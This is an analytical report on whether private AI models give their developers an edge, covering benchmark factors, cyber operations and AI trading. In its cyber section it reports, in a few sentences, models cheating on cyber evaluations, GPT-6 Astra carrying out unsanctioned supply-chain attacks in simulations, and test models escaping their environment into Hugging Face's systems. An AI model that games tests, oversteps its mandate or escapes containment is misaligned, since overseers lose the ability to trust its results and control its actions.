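A general factor can arise because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch makes this point about its own correlations, which have a median of 0.73. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, even if today's best models rank differently from one test to another.

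A high correlation between test scores can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose three old models score 20, 22 and 24 on test A and 24, 22 and 20 on test B, while three new models score 80, 82 and 84 on A and 84, 82 and 80 on B. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.99 and the first principal component captures more than 99 percent of the variation, even though the best new model on test A is the worst on test B.

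Researchers can check for this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each score. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although with so few models the true drop could be zero. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) made a similar adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks, which lowered the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent. The adjustment also removes some real progress. A substantial general factor remains in both studies, so improvement over time explains only part of it.

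Krakauer argues that specialisation is growing underneath the general factor, but the evidence is thin. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onwards, but only four models were in the later group. Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with 7 of them negative. An average near −0.25 is expected when five tests have nearly equal weights, because removing their common part leaves remainders that sum to about zero for each model. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and writing code.

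Even a strong general factor is too imprecise to identify the leader on a particular test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's typical error of 4.6 points is small compared with the gap between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, but it can be larger than the gap between first and second place.

### Which model led where in late 2026

In September 2026, the two leading developers were level on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on both its general index and its index of coding agents. Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task as Fable on the general index. However, each model led on some individual tests.

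| Test | Month in 2026 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar interactive puzzles | September | GPT-6 Astra |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, expert academic questions | September | Anthropic models |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a computer's command line | September | Anthropic models |
| Scientific work at a command line | September | GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional work in several steps | November | GPT-6.2 Astra |
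| Harvey LAB-AA, legal assignments | November | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The Terminal-Bench result is Anthropic's own figure, and the last three rows are OpenAI's. The table shows that the lead was divided, but not who was ahead overall, because companies choose which comparisons to publish. Some margins were large. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* lists 64.6 percent for Astra against 52.6 percent for Fable 5.1 on the scientific test, and 95.9 percent against 84.3 percent on reconstructing objects as 3D models.

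*FrontierMat* (October 2026) adds independent evidence by testing models on problems from materials research. GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97 percent of repeated random samples of the problems. The study also showed that easy tests can hide a lead. Two Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 percent on an older materials test but were 18.7 points apart on the new one.

OpenAI claimed a broader lead in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5 percent of the cost, passed more than twice as many of the legal assignments, and set new highs on two science tests. If these results hold up, one public model was ahead in several kinds of professional work, though the announcement does not show it leading in every field.

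### How large a general lead has to be

The index scale gives a rough way to say when a general lead becomes a lead everywhere. Let G be the holder's general lead over a rival in index points. Let h be the holder's leaning towards an arena, meaning how far its model's score there exceeds its general score, and let r be the rival's leaning. Then

lead in the arena = G + h − r

The holder leads in every arena only if G is larger than the largest value of r − h. Suppose the holder's model is 5 points worse at mathematics than its general score suggests, and the rival's is 5 points better. The holder then needs a general lead of more than 10 points to be ahead in mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart and came out roughly a year apart, so 10 points was about six months' progress at that time.

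A shorter lead would be enough if models leaned less toward particular subjects, and the recent Claude models' mathematics scores were within a point of their general scores. An internal model a full generation ahead of the public ones should therefore beat them on almost every benchmark. But other developers also have internal models, and G has to be measured against those when the rival is another AI company. An insider at OpenAI could lead a bank that uses public models in every arena, but lead Anthropic in only a few scattered ones.

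### Does skill spread from one field to another?

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds.

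In the deep world, a company that trains a private model to write better software also makes it a better negotiator. In the contingent world, the company has to buy negotiation data and train on it to get that improvement, and a rival that specialises in negotiation can spend more on that one skill.

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports the deep view. The company said that the model's skill in cyber operations arose from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to carry on with a long task unaided). If so, Anthropic gained an edge in an arena it had not set out to win. But this is the developer's own explanation, and outsiders cannot test it by retraining the model with the coding data removed. Cyber operations also depend heavily on understanding code, so the skill carried over to a closely related task. The case is weaker evidence that training in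 coding would improve a model's ability to persuade voters or trade shares.

Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such data if general training were enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a second component that separates fields of work rather than ranking models by strength. CyberGym, a cyber security benchmark, sits at the opposite end of this component from several coding benchmarks, so models that were good at those coding benchmarks for their general level were relatively poor at CyberGym. Many scores are missing, however, and the pattern may not be reliable.

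Epoch suggests testing the two views with a benchmark of an unusual skill that no model has been trained on. The materials problems in *FrontierMat* are close to such a test, and the two GPT-6 models stayed ahead of the other three on them in 94 percent of the samples. This result fits the deep view, but nobody outside the companies knows how much materials science was in the training data.

### How safeguards make the public gap uneven

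The gap between a developer's private and public models varies by field because safeguards apply to particular subjects. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they differ in capability only on restricted subjects such as cyber security. When a cyber question is blocked, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers for Fable 5, and the gap is the full difference in capability between Opus 4.8 and the shared model.

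Mythos 5 is a general model, but the advantage it gives someone over Fable 5's users is closer to that of a single-domain secret. Mythos 5 may also give that person a broad advantage over a rival who uses neither model.

The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, such as building a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI plans to relax these limits gradually for vetted users.

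These safeguards also make benchmark results harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 73 with the label "Default Fallback", so the score reflects the public product, including any answers from the fallback model. The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard instead excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Fable 5.2's score therefore covered 113 tasks, while Astra's covered all 122. If the tasks count equally, the exclusion probably did not change which model led, because full marks on the nine excluded tasks would have erased Astra's 5.5-point lead only if Fable scored below about 25 percent on the others.

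### Jaggedness and specialised models

A jagged AI model is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find about equally hard. The Capabilities Index is a poor guide to jaggedness because, as Epoch AI notes, it reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models on average, not for people. If every model fails at a task that a clerk can do, the failure does not count against the leading model.

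The best model in a field can still fail often. In *FrontierMat*, no general-purpose model solved 39 percent of the problems. Different models also make different mistakes. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) examined 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that a perfect selector, choosing the best model for each question, would make 54 percent fewer errors than the top single model at the same cost. Nobody has such a selector, since it would have to predict perfectly which model would be right. But if one model were best at everything, choosing among models would not reduce errors.

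Jaggedness is most harmful when a job has several steps that must all succeed. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of completing each of four steps and a 30 percent chance of completing the fifth. It finishes the job 24 percent of the time. A rival with an 80 percent chance at every step finishes 33 percent of the time, even though it is worse at four of the five steps. An insider with the jagged model could fix this by giving the weak step to a person, but that person would then be one of the complements the edge requires.

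Specialised systems also limit how many fields one general system can lead. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low index scores despite being very capable in their own field. Some specialised systems are adapted from a general model. OpenAI's Astra for Law, a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers, scores higher on the legal assignments than the standard version. The owner of a general model can make such a system more easily than most rivals can, but has to adapt the model separately for each field.

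Nearly all these comparisons are between one general AI model and another, mostly on questions in coding, mathematics, science and office work. The categories that Zeng and Papailiopoulos name for their 133 benchmarks don't include persuasion or trading. An edge depends on the best rival in the arena, which may not be a general AI model. In finance it could be a firm like Renaissance, with decades of trading data and systems built for trading. A private model could answer questions about finance better than every public model and still have no edge over that firm.

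## What a private model adds in cyber operations

Outsiders have measured a private model's advantage more closely in cyber operations than in any other field. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that the model could take over a simulated company network, which no earlier model had done. Within a month AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do it too.

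### What goes in and what comes out

A cyber operation that uses AI needs a model, a computing budget and a target to inspect or attack. The target may be a program's code or a network that the user can already partly access. Developers measure computing use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

The outputs are vulnerabilities, exploits and control of networks. A vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder could use, and an exploit is a working method for using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about.

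Staff at an AI company have a strong model and plenty of computing power, but their access to targets varies. Like anyone else, they can read open-source code, which runs much of the internet. They have no more access to a bank's private software than other outsiders do.

### The 32-step network

AISI's test network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

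Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. These samples are small, and if the two models were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would still be split at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. The newer version also completed a second network, an industrial-control simulation called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

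Models do better on cyber tasks with a larger computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the 32-step network, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. AISI caps shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under that cap, and it always solved the sixth as well when the cap was removed. An insider with free use of a company's computers can therefore get more out of a model than a customer who pays by the token.

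A weaker model can partly compensate by making more attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time needs three attempts to have a more than 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs 22. That many attempts is affordable, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

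But AISI's test networks have no active defenders, so a model can set off an alarm and keep trying. On a real network, the owner may shut the intruder out after the first failed attempt. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which may have inflated some scores.

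### Was Mythos exaggerated?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives different answers for finding flaws and for exploiting them. An attacker needs to do both, for example by spotting a line of code that mishandles memory and then using that mistake to take control of the program.

Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a version of its Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, which Epoch says is because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

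The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. That could reflect a better model, but Anthropic had also just offered up to $100 million of free use to people looking for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE claims that some small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

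The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos Preview has an advantage in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both save human time, which turned out to be the limiting factor.

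### What an unknown flaw is worth

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found thousands of serious zero-days after using Mythos Preview for a few weeks before the announcement. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let it prove later what it had found without revealing it in the meantime.

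A spy or a criminal who alone knows of such a flaw can get into machines that their owners believe are safe. A company that obeys the law has fewer uses for that knowledge. It can repair its own systems first, sell security services or decide whom to warn. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that nation-states are the only attackers who can claim to use offensive cyber operations legitimately. An AI company therefore lacks the legal permission that a government may have, and without it the company cannot lawfully put its knowledge to the most valuable use.

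Hoarded flaws also lose value as other people find them. Suppose a holder has N unknown flaws and others find and fix a share f of them each month. After t months

flaws left = N × (1 − f)^t

If the holder starts with 100 flaws and others fix 5 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 74 are left after six months, compared with 12 if others fix 30 percent a month. An attack that combines several flaws tends to stop working sooner, because fixing any one of them can stop it. At 5 percent a month, an attack that needs three flaws has a 40 percent chance of still working after six months.

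Giving defenders the same AI model raises f most for the flaws that the model is good at finding, which are the ones its developer is likely to hold. It also gives anyone holding a secret flaw more reason to use it at once. In Axelrod's model, a holder waits if an unused secret is likely to survive, and survival becomes less likely once defenders start searching with a strong AI model. Early access for defenders may therefore bring some attacks forward even as it reduces the number that are possible.

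### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to the model. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source projects. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of use and said it would then charge $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written.

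In its May update on the project, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

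Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun, and that its count probably missed some fixes. Schneier finds the low number of fixes suspicious and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures whose details it will not release. Anthropic says it withholds the details because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

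If the figures are right, f depends more on the number of people available to write and install repairs than on the model. A finished repair protects only the users who install it. Companies that fix their own code move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a public model, Opus 4.7, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

### Who gets protected

A developer that gives some defenders a head start has to choose which ones. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by estimating that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to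 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access. This demand gives Anthropic leverage without it having to attack anyone. The company can charge for access and set conditions, and a bank outside the programme has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which is helping JPMorganChase.

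Anthropic has since made the choice less stark by offering limited access. In August it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. In October the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals, who must apply and qualify.

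Governments limit a developer's power to choose who can use its models. Anthropic now works with the US government to expand Glasswing. It also announced that a US export control directive had suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 was back in use by August.

### Astra's Critical designation

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the framework's Critical level in cyber security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, the first at that level. The designation means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding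 each step.

The grade led OpenAI to restrict its own staff before its customers. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that the company paused internal uses of Astra that could not meet stricter controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the public version's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

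Approved defenders get more access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Its Daybreak Blue tier offers general models for defensive work, and its Daybreak Red tier offers models trained to find and test flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations among the conditions. It also reports OpenAI's figures for a set of advanced cyber requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on, completed 1.5 percent with its normal safeguards. Most of that gap probably comes from Sol refusing requests rather than lacking the skill to complete them. In November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a newer specialised model for approved defenders.

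*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside evaluation by Irregular, a security testing company, though Irregular worked with OpenAI on it. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are hard to reconcile with the Critical label unless "well-protected" means something less than "fully hardened". On tasks that test evasion, Astra scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor. AISI's undefended networks do not require evasion, so rising scores on them may overstate progress against real targets.

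An insider using a model secretly would also need it to attack only what it is told to, because an attack that nobody ordered could expose them. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target gets from someone else. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about this for a week.

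### How soon rivals caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Some rivals matched Mythos on the 32-step network in less time.

| Model | AISI result published in 2026 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | By early May | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
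| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release its parameters within days of the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its only successful attack on a weak network came about three months after Mythos Preview's first. Kimi K3 was much further behind at exploitation. Tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. How long the holder of a private model keeps its lead thus depends on the task, and in this case the lead was shorter for attacks on weak networks than for difficult exploits.

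AISI's wider comparison, made before it tested Kimi K3, put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A developer that keeps producing better models can open a new window before the old one closes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June. Later windows may add less against carefully maintained software, because defenders will already have fixed the flaws that earlier models could find, as curl's maintainers had by the time Mythos Preview examined it. A private model also adds less against neglected software and equipment that nobody updates, because these will stay vulnerable to older models.

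## What a private model could earn in financial markets

A developer could trade with a private model instead of selling access to it, and in theory could earn money quickly because trading requires no customers. But public tests from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence that AI models can beat the market, and the closest thing to a public result for an internal model comes from a two-week contest.

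### The case for trading instead of selling

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued in a short social media post in March 2026 that the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI would be in the financial markets, "almost by definition" (quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026). He concluded that the first company to build one would keep it quiet for as long as it could. The argument assumes an AI that beats people at everything, including trading, but a model can be superb at mathematics and still be mediocre at picking shares.

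*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a 2026 essay, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a superhuman model. It argues that AI companies will keep their best models private and build businesses around them. They cannot easily cut costs because they have to keep building better models, and they cannot easily raise prices because open-source competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. Trading is a natural choice because many AI company employees used to work at trading firms, and because language models are already useful for reading press releases and earnings reports. The essay puts the whole industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year.

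Few firms earn a large part of that. Jane Street, one of the most successful, took in $39.6 billion in 2025, including gains on long-term investments, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky – and important* (The Business Times) describes a forecast of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic's annualised revenue as 15 times the current rate, which implies revenue of about $80 billion a year in late 2026. To match that by trading, Anthropic would need two fifths of the industry's trading revenue. Trading would probably leave more profit per dollar of revenue, since Anthropic would not have to run its model for millions of customers, but it would have to win that revenue from firms like Jane Street.

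A developer could also trade with its newest model and sell the previous one. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of keeping the best models from the public.

### What a shared signal is worth

The essay claims that the total value of a trading edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If so, two firms with the same edge would together earn half of what one would earn alone.

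One way to check this is with a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. It has one stock and one round of trading. Some traders know what the stock is worth, and others buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker (a dealer who sets the price) sees only the net total of all orders. When net buying is large, the market maker raises the price in case informed traders are buying. An informed trader who buys more therefore pays more for each share.

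Let n be the number of traders with the same information, σv the typical gap between the share's starting price and its true value, and σu the typical size of the other traders' net orders. The n informed traders together trade √n times as much as one would alone. Their trading closes n/(n + 1) of the price gap on average, so they gain only the remaining 1/(n + 1) on each share. Multiplying the two gives

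total profit = σv × σu × √n / (n + 1)

Suppose the typical gap is $1 and the other traders' net orders typically come to a million shares.

| Traders with the signal | √n / (n + 1) | Total expected profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 0.47 | $471,000 | $236,000 |
| 10 | 0.29 | $287,000 | $29,000 |

Total profit shrinks, as the essay claims, but much more slowly. A second trader reduces it by 6 percent, not by half. The first trader still loses more than half of the original profit, mostly because the second trader takes an equal share. The total falls because a lone trader buys cautiously to keep the price down, whereas each of two traders ignores how their own buying raises the price for the other.

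Competition reduces profit much more when trading is repeated. A lone trader with many rounds to trade in can buy gradually, so the price rises slowly. In Kyle's version with continuous trading, this doubles the profit. If two traders have identical information, neither can gain by waiting, because the other will already have pushed up the price. Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that such traders rush to trade first. As the rounds come closer together, the price reaches the true value almost immediately and the profit approaches zero. The essay may therefore understate how much profit is lost to a second holder when a signal would otherwise stay useful for weeks.

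How much a private model could earn from trading depends largely on whether other models would find the same signals. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, cites research by the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira finding that trading agents built on similar models behave alike when they receive similar market signals. The commentary predicts that dozens of funds using the same two or three models would end up with the same positions. A developer that sold its model to many funds could therefore destroy most of the model's trading value. A competitor's separately trained model might reduce that value less if it found different signals.

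The formula also implies a limit on what even a perfect forecaster can earn from one company's shares. The profit comes from other traders' losses, so it cannot grow unless they trade more or the price is further from the true value. Medallion seems to have faced a similar limit. A developer would therefore earn more by finding many separate signals than by perfecting one.

### Trading contests between AI models

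The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, in which the startup Nof1 gives AI models real money to trade. Its first season ended on 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 MAX came first with $12,231, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126.

In the next season, eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks in four contests with different instructions, starting each contest with $10,000. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that they lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only 6 of 32 results. Some traded far too often. Under the same instructions, Qwen made 1,418 trades and xAI's Grok 4.20 158.

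Two weeks is too short to tell skill from luck, and academic researchers have run longer tests with mixed results. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models in live markets for 50 days. Models that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in another, and high scores on general benchmarks did not reliably lead to better trading, so a general lead between models may not carry over to finance. In *StockBench* (2025), which lasted several months, most models struggled to beat a simple strategy of buying and holding shares.

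*When Agents Trade* (2025) found that AI agents (programs that let a model act on its own) often beat buying and holding in live trading of shares and cryptocurrencies. But the results varied widely. One agent lost 38.72 percent on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91 percent when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With gaps that large, a few good results could easily be luck.

### Separating skill from a rising market

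A fund can also make money without skill, just by owning shares while the market rises. Analysts therefore split a return into the part that comes from exposure to the market and the part left over, which they call alpha. In its simplest form,

return above cash = β × market return above cash + α

where β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market and α is alpha. If the market falls 18.6 percent and an investor has half of a portfolio in an index fund and half in cash, the portfolio loses about 9.3 percent. The investor did better than the market but showed no skill at choosing shares.

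In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) applied a fuller version of this method to 91 simulated runs by six models. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold stock in at most 10 of 56 large US companies, and could adjust its portfolio after every fifth trading day. Wang replayed the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

| Period | Range of the six models' average returns | S&P 500 fund | Trend-following rule |
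|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| 2022 | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% |
| 2020 | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% | 67.4% |

The models lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14 percent a year would have been detectable. The average alpha across all runs is better evidence, and it was −2.3 percent a year (95 percent confidence interval: −4.7 to 0.1 percent).

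Wang also replaced each stock the agents traded with a random one from the same sector. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices on average, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill. The agents favored companies with good news, but two of the models earned about as much without the headlines. During the 2020 crash, the agents cut their shareholdings from 69 percent of their money at the market's peak to 14 percent at its low, then missed much of the recovery.

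The models tested were small and mid-sized, so a flagship model might do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest return in two of the three periods, but it had only one run in each period, and returns from two runs of the same model typically differed by about 5 percentage points.

### Models that have seen the answers

Traders usually test a strategy on past prices. This works badly for language models, because their training data may include what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a government loan to Kodak. A model trained on both the announcement and the next day's news has learned that the share price jumped, so its forecast of a rise may just repeat that news.

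To measure how much GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized, Wang asked it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the true figure could have been zero.

*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids the problem by training models only on text from before a given date. A portfolio based on one such model's reading of the news earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 33.0 for a version that had seen later text. The later text therefore raised the return by about a sixth. The 28.3 basis points earned without it suggest that a language model can extract useful information from the news, which is more encouraging than Wang's results.

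Careless timing can create a false profit even when the model has memorized nothing. Wang tested a rule of buying a company's shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 32 basis points per trade when Wang matched each headline to that day's closing price, but many headlines came out after the market had closed. When Wang allowed trades only from the next morning, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

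### The missing evidence on internal models

No public evidence shows that an AI company has made money by trading with its internal model. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence, an AI company with no public product, is trading internally, but gives no evidence for them.

The closest case is Grok 4.20, which entered the second Alpha Arena season as an undisclosed "mystery model". ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that it gained 12 percent on average and made money in all four contests. The other seven models made money in only 2 of their 28 results. However, all four contests covered the same kind of shares over two weeks, so a single lucky judgment about the market could have produced all four profits.

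Successful traders have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of evidence does not prove that nobody is doing it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote in a blog post that Bloomberg quotes that once trading agents begin to succeed, "you will not hear about it for a while."

An internal model would also need other resources to trade profitably. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models cannot make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and a data platform to have a chance. Jim Moran, who writes about these contests, thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, which has private research and executes trades more cheaply. Izydorczyk adds that trading firms keep their practical methods secret, so those methods are missing from the models' training data. An AI company could hire experienced traders or partner with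 a fund, but it would have to share the profits.

More capable systems might have an advantage that today's tests cannot show. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes a future in which AI agents understand how people trade but people cannot understand the agents. He compares this to a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that expert commentators first took for a mistake. If rivals could not understand a private model's trades, they would find them harder to copy, and the model's exclusivity window might last longer. But Kyle's market maker raises the price with the size of the buy orders, whether or not it understands the reason for them, so the model's own buying would still push up the price it pays.

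### Betting on news about AI

Someone at an AI company can also trade on secret information without using a model. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The bets raised suspicions of insider trading, but the winners may just have guessed well.

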